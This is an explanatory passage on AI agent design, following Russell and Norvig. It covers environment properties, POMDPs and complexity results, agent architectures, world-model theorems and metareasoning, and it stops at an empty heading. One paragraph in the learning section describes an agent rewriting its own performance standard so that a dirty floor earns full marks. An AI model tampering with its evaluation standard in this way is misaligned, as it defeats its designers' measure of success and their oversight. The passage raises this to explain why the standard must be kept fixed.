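In a *deterministic* environment, the current state and the agents' actions fix the next state. Backgammon is not deterministic, because it uses dice. Chess is deterministic even though neither player can predict the other, because the definition ignores uncertainty that comes purely from other agents' choices. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig distinguish "nondeterministic" models, which list the possible outcomes ("there's a chance of rain tomorrow"), from "stochastic" models, which give them probabilities ("there's a 25% chance of rain tomorrow"). Hidden facts can have the same effect as chance. In the first edition, poker counts as deterministic for a player who can keep track of the order of the cards and as nondeterministic for anyone else.

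In each episode of an *episodic* task, the agent receives a percept and performs one action, which has no effect on later episodes. An inspector's verdict on one part does not change whether the next part is defective. In a *sequential* task such as chess, an early move can decide the game. The same activity may be episodic at one scale and sequential at another. A chess tournament is a series of largely independent games, but the moves within each game depend on one another.

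An environment is *dynamic* if it can change while the agent is deliberating. Taxi driving is dynamic because traffic keeps moving while the agent decides what to do, so not deciding amounts to doing nothing. Chess with a clock is *semidynamic* because the board stays the same while a player thinks, but the player's prospects get worse as time passes.

States, time, percepts and actions can each be *discrete* or *continuous*. Chess has a finite number of positions and moves, while a car's speed and steering angle vary smoothly. Images from a digital camera are strictly discrete, but designers usually treat them as continuous.

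Finally, an environment is *known* if the agent or its designer knows the rules that determine the result of each action, or the probability of each possible result. This property describes their knowledge rather than the environment itself, and it is separate from observability. A solitaire player knows the rules but cannot see the face-down cards, while a newcomer to a video game may see the entire screen without knowing what the buttons do. The fourth edition adds that the performance measure may also be unknown, as when a taxi picks up a stranger who might prefer a quick ride or a gentle one.

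Taxi driving falls on the harder side of every property except the last, since a driver mostly knows how cars and roads work.

### Medical diagnosis, described twice

Labels such as "episodic" and "sequential" apply to a description of a task, so describing the same work differently can change them. Russell and Norvig point out that medical diagnosis is episodic if the system only selects a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, but sequential if it can also propose tests and follow the patient through treatment.

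Suppose a patient's symptoms indicate a 30% chance of a certain disease. In the labelling version of the task, the system says whether the patient has the disease, earns a point if it is right, and moves on to the next patient. Its best answer is "no disease", which is right 70% of the time.

In the version that covers the patient's care, the system can order a test, treat the patient or send them home. The designer deducts 100 points for sending home someone who is ill, 20 for the side effects of treatment and 2 for the test. Treatment always cures the disease. The test comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 10% of those who don't.

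Without a test, treatment costs 20 points and discharge costs an average of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the system should treat a patient who is probably healthy. But testing first is better still. A positive result, which occurs 34% of the time, raises the chance of disease to 79%, and the system should then treat. A negative result lowers it to about 4.5%, and the system should then send the patient home, at an average cost of about 4.5 points. The expected cost of the whole plan is

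$$2 + 0.34\times 20 + 0.66\times 4.5 \approx 11.8$$

The test is valuable only because it improves the next decision, so an episodic description has no place for it. The two versions also use different performance measures, so one favours the answer "no disease" and the other favours treatment over discharge. The number of agents can also change. Russell and Norvig classify diagnosis as a single-agent task because it isn't useful to describe a disease as an agent, but they note that a real system may have to deal with uncooperative patients and sceptical staff.

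### Decision processes with hidden states

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations, which correspond to percepts. A transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. An observation function $O(o\mid s',a)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ scores each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Russell and Subramanian's environment, with its transition function and filter, is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1, except that it uses a utility function instead of rewards.

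The agent's aim is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. If there is no last step, the usual aim is a discounted total

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Because the agent cannot see the state, it works with a *belief* $b$, which assigns a probability to each state. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it calculates a new belief:

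$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o\mid b,a)}$$

In the medical test example, the patient's condition doesn't change, so the sum equals the old probability. After a positive result, the new probability of disease is 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.34, or 79%. The belief contains everything in the percept sequence that matters for future decisions, so an agent that keeps it up to date can discard the individual percepts.

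Most of the seven properties correspond to a feature of this model. If each observation reveals the state, the environment is fully observable and the model becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. The environment is known if the designer can write down $T$ and $O$. In an episodic task, the agent's actions do not affect later states. Adding a second agent requires extending the model. In the basic model, the state does not change while the agent chooses an action, however long that takes, so the model leaves out one of the taxi's difficulties.

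### Which properties cost the most

Researchers can use the formal model to ask how much computation each property adds. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares versions of the problem that differ in what the agent can observe. With full observation, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, even when actions have random outcomes. The deterministic version can also be solved very fast on many processors working in parallel, but the random version probably cannot. With partial observation over a limited number of steps, the problem becomes *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial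 amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no polynomial-time solution, though nobody has proved it. Even after unlimited computation beforehand, an agent probably could not follow the best policy using only polynomial time and memory while it is running.

With no observations, the problem is *NP-complete*, a class that computer scientists believe to be easier than PSPACE-complete. A blind agent's plan is just a list of actions, and it is quick to check how well a given list performs. A plan for an agent that receives a yes-or-no observation at each step needs a branch for every sequence of answers, and there are over a billion such sequences after 30 steps. However, the blind agent's best plan can never score higher than the best plan that uses observations.

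Partial observation makes a task even harder when the number of steps has no limit. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy scores above a given threshold. With discounting, a designer can still get as close as desired to the best score. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first hundred steps adds less than 0.0003 to the total, so planning a hundred steps ahead is nearly as good as planning for ever.

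Adding a second agent makes a task harder to solve computationally, even when both agents share a goal. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues (2002) studied teams whose members share a reward but act on separate observations. They showed that finding the best joint policy for two or more agents over a limited number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP). NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, but nobody has proved this for PSPACE-complete problems.

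A lone agent can compare its actions at each belief separately. On a team, each member's best action depends on what the others will do after observations it cannot see, so the designer has to consider their policies together. If two robots each choose between two actions five times and receive a yes-or-no observation between choices, each robot has 31 situations to plan for. Each therefore has 2<sup>31</sup> possible policies, which makes about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> pairs.

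| Version of the task | Cost of finding the best policy in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Fully observable, one agent | Polynomial time |
| No observations, limited steps | NP-complete |
| Partially observable, one agent, limited steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Partially observable, cooperating agents, limited steps | NEXP-complete |
| Partially observable, one agent, unlimited steps | No algorithm decides every case |

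Hidden information and separated teammates therefore make a task far harder than chance does, but the comparison depends on factors missing from Russell and Norvig's list. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* includes the type of policy, the number of actions relative to states and how compactly the designer describes the system. Compactness matters because "polynomial time" is measured relative to the length of the description. A vacuum world with 30 squares fits into a few lines of rules, but it has 30 × 2<sup>30</sup> states, or about 32 billion, and an algorithm that visits every state would be slow even with full observation. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) find in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* that, depending on the policy type and representation, the problems range from highly parallelizable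 to needing exponential memory.

A designer can also accept a policy that is worse than the best possible one. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers only policies with a short description. This restriction changes the partially observable problem from PSPACE-complete to NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete, a class that is no harder and probably easier. The problem is still far from tractable, since even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is hard. All these results concern the worst case, and a particular task may have structure that makes it much easier.

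### What the labels leave out

Two tasks can have all the same labels and differ greatly in difficulty. Go and noughts and crosses, played without a clock, are both fully observable, multiagent, deterministic, sequential, static, discrete and known. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 positions that can arise in play, and a child can learn never to lose. Go has about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions. Chess has the same labels too, but Russell and Norvig note that AlphaGo defeated all human players at Go about twenty years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. After the chess match, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut predicted that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go.

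One way to get a number is to measure performance across many tasks. Russell and Norvig recommend testing an agent on an *environment class*, such as simulated traffic with varying roads and weather, because a design tuned to one scenario may fail in others. The agent's score is its average over the class. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took this idea to its limit in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where the class contains every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1. They define the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

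$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Simple environments count the most. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Hutter's AIXI agent has the highest possible score.

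The measure applies to any agent without sorting tasks into kinds, but nobody can calculate it exactly, because no algorithm finds the shortest program for every environment. The measure also depends on the programming language used to define program length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this choice can change the scores so drastically that they called the measure subjective. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe objected in 2010 that the measure ignores how quickly an agent acts, and proposed tests with a time limit.

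Legg and Hutter's formula scores agents, and the only number it assigns to a task is the length of its description. That length is not a reliable measure of difficulty, since Go has shorter rules than chess but was harder for computers. The formula is a precise ideal of general ability, but an engineer cannot use it to predict how hard a particular task will be.

### The taxi thirty years later

In the first edition of their textbook (1995), Russell and Norvig wrote that an automated taxi was "somewhat beyond the capabilities of existing technology", although most of the components existed in some form. They kept nearly the same remark in the third edition but dropped it from the fourth. The fourth edition's introduction reports that Waymo's test vehicles had driven 10 million miles on public roads by 2018 without a serious accident, with a human driver taking over about once every 6,000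 miles. Waymo began a commercial taxi service soon afterwards and now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat.

The old remark is out of date for those cities. But Waymo's task is narrower than the one in the textbook, which includes rural lanes and Alaskan winters. Its cars stay within service areas that the company has mapped in detail, and a car can request advice from remote staff in unclear situations. The maps make the environment better known, and laser sensors make more of it observable. Other drivers' intentions are still hidden, and traffic still moves while the car's computer decides, so the textbook's labels still apply even though the task is much easier.

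## Five designs for the inside of an agent

After describing the task, a designer must decide what goes inside the agent program. Russell and Norvig describe four basic designs, ranging from simple reflex agents to agents that weigh utilities, and a way to turn any of them into an agent that learns.

| Design | What it stores | What it computes at each step | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Rules | The rule that fits the current percept | The right action depends on something out of view |
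| Model-based reflex | Rules, a model of the world, an estimate of its current state | A new estimate, then the rule that fits it | The right action depends on the destination |
| Goal-based | Model, estimate, goal | A sequence of actions that reaches the goal | Many sequences reach the goal, or none is sure to |
| Utility-based | Model, estimate, utility function | The expected utility of each action | The model or the utilities are wrong |
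| Learning | Any of the above, with parts that revise it | An action, and changes to its own components | The feedback is poor |

### Reflexes

A simple reflex agent stores *condition–action rules*, such as "if the car in front is braking, brake". At each step it turns the current percept into a description of the situation, finds the first rule that matches and carries out that rule's action. A few logic gates may be enough to do this. The three-line vacuum program is a simple reflex agent, and people have similar rules, such as blinking when something approaches the eye.

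The simple reflex design works only if the environment is fully observable. On some older cars, a single camera image does not always show whether the rear lights are brake lights, tail lights or turn signals. A taxi with this design would either brake continually behind such a car or never brake at all.

The vacuum robot has the same problem if it loses its location sensor. It has only two possible percepts, [Dirty] and [Clean]. It should suck when it perceives [Dirty], but it has to make the same fixed move whenever it perceives [Clean]. If that move is Left, a robot that starts in square A pushes against the wall forever. If it is Right, the same thing happens to a robot that starts in square B.

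The robot can escape by flipping a coin. Each flip has an even chance of moving it to the other square and otherwise leaves it in place, so the average number of moves $N$ satisfies $N = 1 + N/2$, which gives $N = 2$. Russell and Norvig call this a useful trick but say that an agent acting alone can usually do much better with a more sophisticated design that doesn't randomize.

### Memory and a model

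Suppose the robot can remember its last move. After one move to the left it must be in A, because it either came from B or was already in A and hit the wall. A move to the right then takes it to B. It reaches the other square in one move if it started in B and in two if it started in A, for an average of 1.5 moves and a maximum of two. The coin-flipping robot has no maximum, and about one time in a thousand it is still in its first square after ten moves. The robot with a memory can also stop once it has visited both squares, which the coin-flipping robot can't do because it has no record of where it has been.

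The gap grows quickly with distance. In a clean corridor of 100 squares, a coin-flipping robot needs an average of 9,900 moves to get from one end to the other. A robot that counts its moves can visit every square in at most 198 moves by going left 99 times, to make sure it reaches the left end, and then right 99 times.

Besides memory, the robot needs to know that Left leads from B to A and has no effect in A. Such knowledge is a *model* of the world, and an agent that uses it is a *model-based* agent. At each step, a model-based reflex agent combines its old estimate of the state, its last action and the new percept into a new estimate, then applies its rules to that estimate. According to *The Structure of Agents (Russell Norvig)*, a reader's summary on Alex's Notes, the textbook's later wording divides the model into a *transition model* and a *sensor model*. These play the same roles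 as the transition and observation functions of a POMDP. A sensor model might include the fact that water drops on a camera lens produce drop-shaped blobs in the image.

In their first edition, Russell and Norvig wrote that an agent needs such memory when two states of the world produce the same percept but require different actions.

### Goals and utilities

In a house with several rooms and a charger, a model-based reflex robot has rules for reaching the charger from each room. If the owner moves the charger, somebody has to rewrite those rules. A goal-based robot stores the goal "be at the charger" separately from its model. It uses the model to predict where different sequences of moves would lead and searches for one that ends at the charger. The owner then has to change only the goal.

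A change in the model affects the agent's behaviour in the same way. If it starts to rain, a goal-based taxi can update its estimate of how well its brakes work, and every decision that depends on braking changes. This flexibility requires more computation, since the agent has to work out consequences that a reflex agent's designer worked out in advance.

However, a goal provides no way to compare a good plan with a mediocre one. Suppose the robot has one dirty square left and 100 time steps remaining in its shift. The designer awards a point for each step in which that square is clean. The robot can get the square clean in 10 steps by taking the short route across a rug, but there is a 10% chance that it will get stuck in the fringe and never arrive. The long route around the rug takes 30 steps and always works.

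| Route | Chance of success | Points if it succeeds | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 90% | 90 | 81 |
| Around the rug | 100% | 70 | 70 |

The robot should therefore cross the rug. But if its goal is to clean the square before the shift ends, and it picks the plan most likely to succeed, it will go around, even if the long route takes 99 steps and earns a single point. With a stricter goal, such as cleaning the square within 20 steps, it would cross the rug even if the chance of getting stuck were 90%. A robot that maximizes expected points crosses only if that chance is below about 22%.

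A utility-based agent makes this comparison by using its model to calculate each action's expected utility, and it can weigh conflicting goals, such as speed and safety, in the same way. Russell and Norvig describe the utility function as an internal version of the performance measure, and an agent that maximizes it is rational by the designer's standard only if the two agree. Goals are still useful when they are enough to guide the agent, because it can act as soon as it finds a plan that works. Russell and Norvig note in the first edition that a designer can sometimes translate a utility function into goals that lead to exactly the same decisions.

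### Learning

All four designs depend on what the designer put into them. Russell and Norvig illustrate the danger with the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and then drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and she will repeat this dozens of times without changing her plan. The utility-based robot would make a similar mistake if the rug actually trapped it 30% of the time. Crossing would then be worth only 63 points, but the robot would still cross at every opportunity because its model uses a figure of 10%.

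There is also the labour of writing everything by hand. Alan Turing estimated it in 1950 and concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". He proposed to build machines that learn and then teach them. Russell and Norvig divide such an agent into four parts:

- The *performance element* chooses actions. It is the whole agent as described so far, in any of the four designs.
- The *critic* judges how well the agent is doing by a fixed performance standard.
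- The *learning element* uses the critic's feedback to change the performance element.
- The *problem generator* suggests actions that may teach the agent something, even if they look worse in the short run.

In the robot's case, the performance element sends it across the rug. After the robot gets stuck in 30 of its first 100 crossings, the learning element raises the estimated risk to about 30%, and the performance element switches to the long route. The robot then receives no more evidence about the rug, so it would never detect the change if the owner trimmed the fringe. The problem generator therefore sends it across the rug occasionally to check whether the risk has changed, accepting a slightly worse expected outcome on those trips.

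The learning element can correct this estimate without information about what the designer wants, because it only has to compare predictions with what happened. But it needs the critic to learn that being stuck is *bad*, because percepts don't indicate whether an outcome is good or bad. A chess program may perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but it needs a standard that defines this as a good result. Similarly, a taxi that receives no tips after shaking its passengers about can learn to drive more gently only if the standard counts lost tips against it.

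Russell and Norvig say that the standard must be fixed and that a designer should think of it as outside the agent, because the agent must not adjust it to fit its own behaviour. If the learning element could change the standard as well as the performance element, the easiest way to improve the agent's score would be to change the standard so that a dirty floor earned full marks. The requirement seems right, but an engineer has to enforce it, since the critic in a real robot may well run on the same computer as everything else. Preventing the agent from changing the standard also doesn't ensure that the standard is a good one.

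### Does a capable agent need a model of the world?

Model-based, goal-based and utility-based agents all store a model, and accurate models of real environments are hard to learn. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks argued that agents can do without a model because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his position as the claim that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, without explicit representation of the world.

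Brooks built robots out of layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, wandering and heading for distant places. Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans from offices. Its wheels stopped when it was in front of a can, and its arm started to move when the wheels stopped. The part that found cans sent no signal to the part that moved the arm. Herbert did not need to store the fact that it had found a can, because it could sense that its wheels were still.

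Brooks's approach also works for the vacuum robot without a location sensor. Instead of a memory, the designer can give it a sensor that detects when it has just hit a wall, and the rule "if the square is clean, move Right after a bump and otherwise Left". It then reaches the other square as quickly as the robot with a memory. The long corridor is harder, because a robot in the middle receives the same percept whichever way it was travelling. So what an agent can do without memory depends partly on what its designer can make it able to sense.

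Later work in machine learning has provided evidence for both sides. Researchers have trained agents that handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit world model, but some systems of this kind seem to have learned one anyway. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) discusses a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the language model, and when they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match.

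An experiment on one system cannot show that every capable agent needs a model. According to Richens and colleagues, the *good regulator theorem* of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) proves only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible follows a deterministic policy, which might be to take the same action in every state. This is much weaker than the theorem's famous slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

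### Models of cause and effect

Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about agents that can cope with changed conditions. They represent the environment as a Bayesian network whose arrows run from causes to effects. The agent makes one decision, which does not affect the environment, and receives a description of any change.

Their example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has had a certain treatment. Knowing only that a disease and a symptom tend to occur together does not help the doctor predict what the treatment will do. If the disease causes the symptom, curing the disease should relieve the symptom, but suppressing the symptom with a drug will not cure the disease. A doctor who makes good decisions under every such change must therefore know what causes what.

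The theorem assumes that the agent decides optimally after every change to the individual variables and every random mixture of such changes. Its decisions then determine the entire network of causes that affect the utility, except in a negligible set of finely balanced cases. The proof varies the proportions of a mixture until the agent's decision flips, then calculates the network's probabilities from the proportions at which it flips. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered network is slightly inaccurate and may lack some weak causes.

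These assumptions are demanding. Few agents face changes in every variable of their environment, let alone handle them all well. The theorem also assumes that the decision does not affect the environment, so it does not apply to a robot that moves around and cleans things. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

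### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that acts over many steps and accepts different goals. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules do not change. The agent observes the state fully and does not randomize. A goal may be to reach a state now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives, as in "fix the machine, or find an engineer". The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

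The theorem is that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An investigator can recover probabilities from an agent by offering it bets. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that Right takes the robot from A to B only 70% of the time, and the investigator wants to find this number without access to the robot's code. The investigator gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways, both of which involve trying Right from A ten times. It can press one button first and then succeed at most $r$ times, or press another first and then succeed more than $r$ times. The button it presses shows which alternative it is pursuing.

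At $r=6$, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so a perfect agent presses the second button. At $r=7$, the chance of at most seven successes is 62%, so it presses the first. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7. More attempts make the estimate finer, and repeating the procedure for every state and action produces a complete transition model.

The error depends on $\delta$ because a less reliable agent switches less cleanly. If the true probability is 0.7 and the agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate at depth 101, the error is at most 0.07. The same bound holds for an agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate at depth 901. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model to reach that rate on long sequences of subgoals.

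Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. These results are encouraging, but the environments were tiny.

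A second theorem covers *myopic* agents, which care only about the next state. Even if such an agent is optimal, an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices. The agent has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state, but not the probability that it will. The theorems therefore do not refute Brooks's position for agents with short horizons. The theorem for deeper goals also does not cover a robot built for one job.

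### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about the agent function, extended to take a goal as an input, so it holds for any program that produces that function. Even a vast table with a row for every goal and history would "contain" a world model in this sense, although nothing in it would look like one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their result is compatible with much of what Brooks believed about how to build agents, but it rules out an agent that handles a wide range of long tasks without having learned, in some form, how its environment works.

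*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, provided that $\delta$ is below one half, and to environments that the agent cannot fully observe. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, an optimal agent's choices still reveal the transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so after the first action the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. It only has to calculate correctly which alternative is more likely.

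The result also depends on goals that refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to observations, and might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. Speed matters in most practical tasks, so the extension is a weaker guide to them than its title suggests.

Yamin and colleagues study an agent that must work out from its own experience which of several environments it is in. They prove that if near-optimal behaviour in two environments passes through the same observed state, but the best actions there are incompatible, the agent's memory must differ between the two. This is similar to the condition for memory in Russell and Norvig's first edition, and to the case of the robot that perceives [Clean] and needs to go right in A but left in B. The coin-flipper can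 do without memory only by performing worse. An agent can tell two environments apart without a full transition model. To recover such a model from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is good enough to predict the value of actions for a set of test goals.

These theorems are easy to overinterpret, partly because "world model" has several meanings. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term covers video generators and learned simulators as well as models that predict the effects of actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 result as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and calls world modelling a crucial missing piece for agents built on language models. But if every sufficiently general agent already encodes a model, the theorem alone gives no reason to build a separate one. Any reason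 to build one must come from other advantages, such as learning from less data or making the agent's plans easier to check.

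## Deciding how long to think

A utility-based taxi compares manoeuvres by predicting the outcome of each, but the traffic keeps moving while it calculates. At 50 km/h, the taxi travels about 14 metres for every second it spends deciding. Ranking manoeuvres by expected utility doesn't account for this delay, so an agent that always looks for the best action may find it too late.

### Satisficing and type II rationality

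Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that people and firms choose the best of all their options. Herbert Simon objected that nobody has the information or the computing capacity to do this. In 1955 he proposed that a decision-maker sets an *aspiration level* and takes the first option that reaches it. He called this *satisficing*, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

Suppose a taxi's route planner generates routes one at a time. Each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points, and the delay from generating another one subtracts 2 points. The best aspiration level is then 80. If the planner already has a route worth 80, the next one has a 20% chance of being better, by 10 points on average. The expected gain from another attempt is therefore 2 points, which only offsets the delay. The planner should keep generating routes until it has one worth at least 80.

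Russell and Subramanian note that researchers calculated optimal aspiration levels for certain problems but adjusted only the level, not the rest of the agent's design. Horvitz (1987) argues in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* that simple satisficing rules may fall far short of what a more careful analysis would achieve, and that the loss can be serious in fields such as medicine.

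I. J. Good proposed a stricter standard in 1971. His type I rationality leaves out the time and effort of working out what to do. *Type II rationality* is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The route planner meets this standard if it stops at 80, because it has only one kind of calculation to do. Most agents must also choose *which* calculations to do. Good had already suggested in 1968 that a chess program could decide in this way which lines of play to examine.

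### Algorithms that can stop at any time

An agent gains nothing from stopping its program early if the program produces no answer until it finishes. Incomplete results can be useful, such as a partly sorted file, or a rough probability of disease when the patient cannot wait. Horvitz observed that computer scientists mostly studied how long algorithms take to finish, as if such results were worthless. He recommended *flexible* methods, whose results improve steadily with extra time and approach the best answer. The agent should keep computing as long as the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the loss from delay. Flexible methods usually take longer to reach the complete answer, because producing usable results along the way is extra work.

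Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term *anytime algorithm* in 1988. *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) lists three requirements for such an algorithm: the agent can pause and resume it with almost no overhead, it gives an answer whenever it is stopped, and its answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. Newton's method for square roots qualifies, because a program with little time can use any of the successive guesses.

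A *performance profile* gives the expected quality of an anytime algorithm's answer after a given running time. Dean and Boddy used such profiles to divide a robot courier's thinking time between choosing the order in which to visit its addresses and planning the paths between them. Suppose the robot has three seconds before it must set out. Successive seconds spent on the order would shorten the trip by 10, 4 and 1 seconds, and successive seconds spent on the paths would shorten it by 6, 5 and 2. The robot should spend one second on the order and two on the paths, which shortens the trip by 21 seconds.

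The robot can find this schedule by always picking the larger of the next two gains. Dean and Boddy proved that their version of this procedure is optimal if the agent knows its deadlines, the benefits are independent and each algorithm has diminishing returns. Without diminishing returns, the procedure can fail badly. If the third second spent on the order saved 50 seconds instead of 1, the robot should spend all its time on the order, but it would never reach that third second.

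A performance profile is an average over many problems, so the robot cannot use it to tell whether its current problem is nearly solved or whether further thought would change its choice.

### The value of a computation

To decide how long an agent should think, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald valued individual steps of reasoning, in work collected in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. At any moment the agent has a default action, the one that looks best so far. It can take that action or do another computation, which might lead it to choose a different action. The value of the computation is the expected gain from that possible change, minus the loss from the delay.

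Suppose action A is worth 10 points, and action B is worth either 4 or 14 with equal probability. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that acts now takes A and gets 10. If it first works out what B is worth, half the time it finds 14 and switches to B, and half the time it finds 4 and stays with A. Its expected score is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, a gain of 2. The computation is therefore worth doing only if the time it takes lowers the score by less than 2 points.

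De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the general rule in terms of beliefs. Let $b$ be what the agent believes now and $b'$ what it will believe after computation $c$, which it cannot know in advance. Then

$$VOC(c,b)=E_{b'}\left[\max_{a}E[U(a)\mid b']\right]-\max_{a}E[U(a)\mid b]-cost(c)$$

In the example, the three terms are 12, 10 and the cost of the time. The agent should do the computation with the highest value, update its beliefs and repeat. When no computation has a positive value, it should act.

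The gain depends on how uncertain the agent is about B as well as on how good B looks. In each row below, A is worth 10 and B is worth 9 on average:

| B's possible values | Expected score after finding out | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 or 14 | 12 | 2 |
| −6 or 24 | 17 | 7 |

In the top row, the agent would learn something about B but nothing that could improve its choice, so it should not spend any time on the question.

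### Who decides how long to decide?

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation that takes time, so the agent would have to work out whether that calculation was worthwhile, and so on without end. Even one extra level can be too much because, as Russell and Subramanian point out, choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem. An agent with 100 possible computations and time for ten of them has 10<sup>20</sup> sequences to compare.

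Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, evaluate each computation as if it were the last one before the agent acts. Under this *single-step assumption*, the agent applies a formula that takes fairly little computation instead of comparing whole sequences of computations. The agent doesn't check whether applying the formula is worth the time. In effect, the designer has decided that in advance for every decision the agent will face. Horvitz mentions another practical limit, a cap on the share of its resources that an agent may use for *metareasoning*, or reasoning about which computations to do.

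The assumption can make an agent stop thinking too soon. Suppose A has a utility of 10 and B has an expected utility of 5, but B's utility depends on two unknown features. Each is equally likely to raise it or lower it by 4, and checking a feature reduces the agent's utility by 0.2. After one check, B's expected utility is either 9 or 1, and the agent would choose A in both cases. The formula therefore gives a single check a value of −0.2, and the agent chooses A without checking. But if the first check raises B's expected utility to 9, a second has an even chance of raising it to 13. An agent that planned to make the second check only in that case would gain 0.75 on average from better choices and lose 0.3 on average to checking. Russell and Wefald acknowledged that the assumption is untenable in general, but used it to play Othello.

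### Results in Othello

The standard method for a game like Othello was *alpha-beta search*, which examines every line of play to a fixed depth except those it can prove irrelevant. Russell and Wefald's program instead repeatedly examined the position with the highest estimated value of computation. Both programs used the same formula to judge positions, but Russell and Wefald's beat alpha-beta soundly while examining significantly fewer of them.

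A later version made finer choices. The original program examined all the possible replies to a position together, whereas the new one could stop after a few. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper from around 1990 that went online much later, gives the results:

| Opponent | Games won by the new program | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions examined by the new program | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
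|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, depth 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, depth 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Russell called these results preliminary. Eight games are weak evidence of which program was stronger at depth 6, since a player wins at least six out of eight games against an equal opponent about 14% of the time. The saving is more convincing, because at depth 6 the program held its own while examining about one position for every 60 that alpha-beta did. However, the count leaves out the time the program spent choosing positions, so it overstates the saving in computing time.

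### Choosing computations as a decision process

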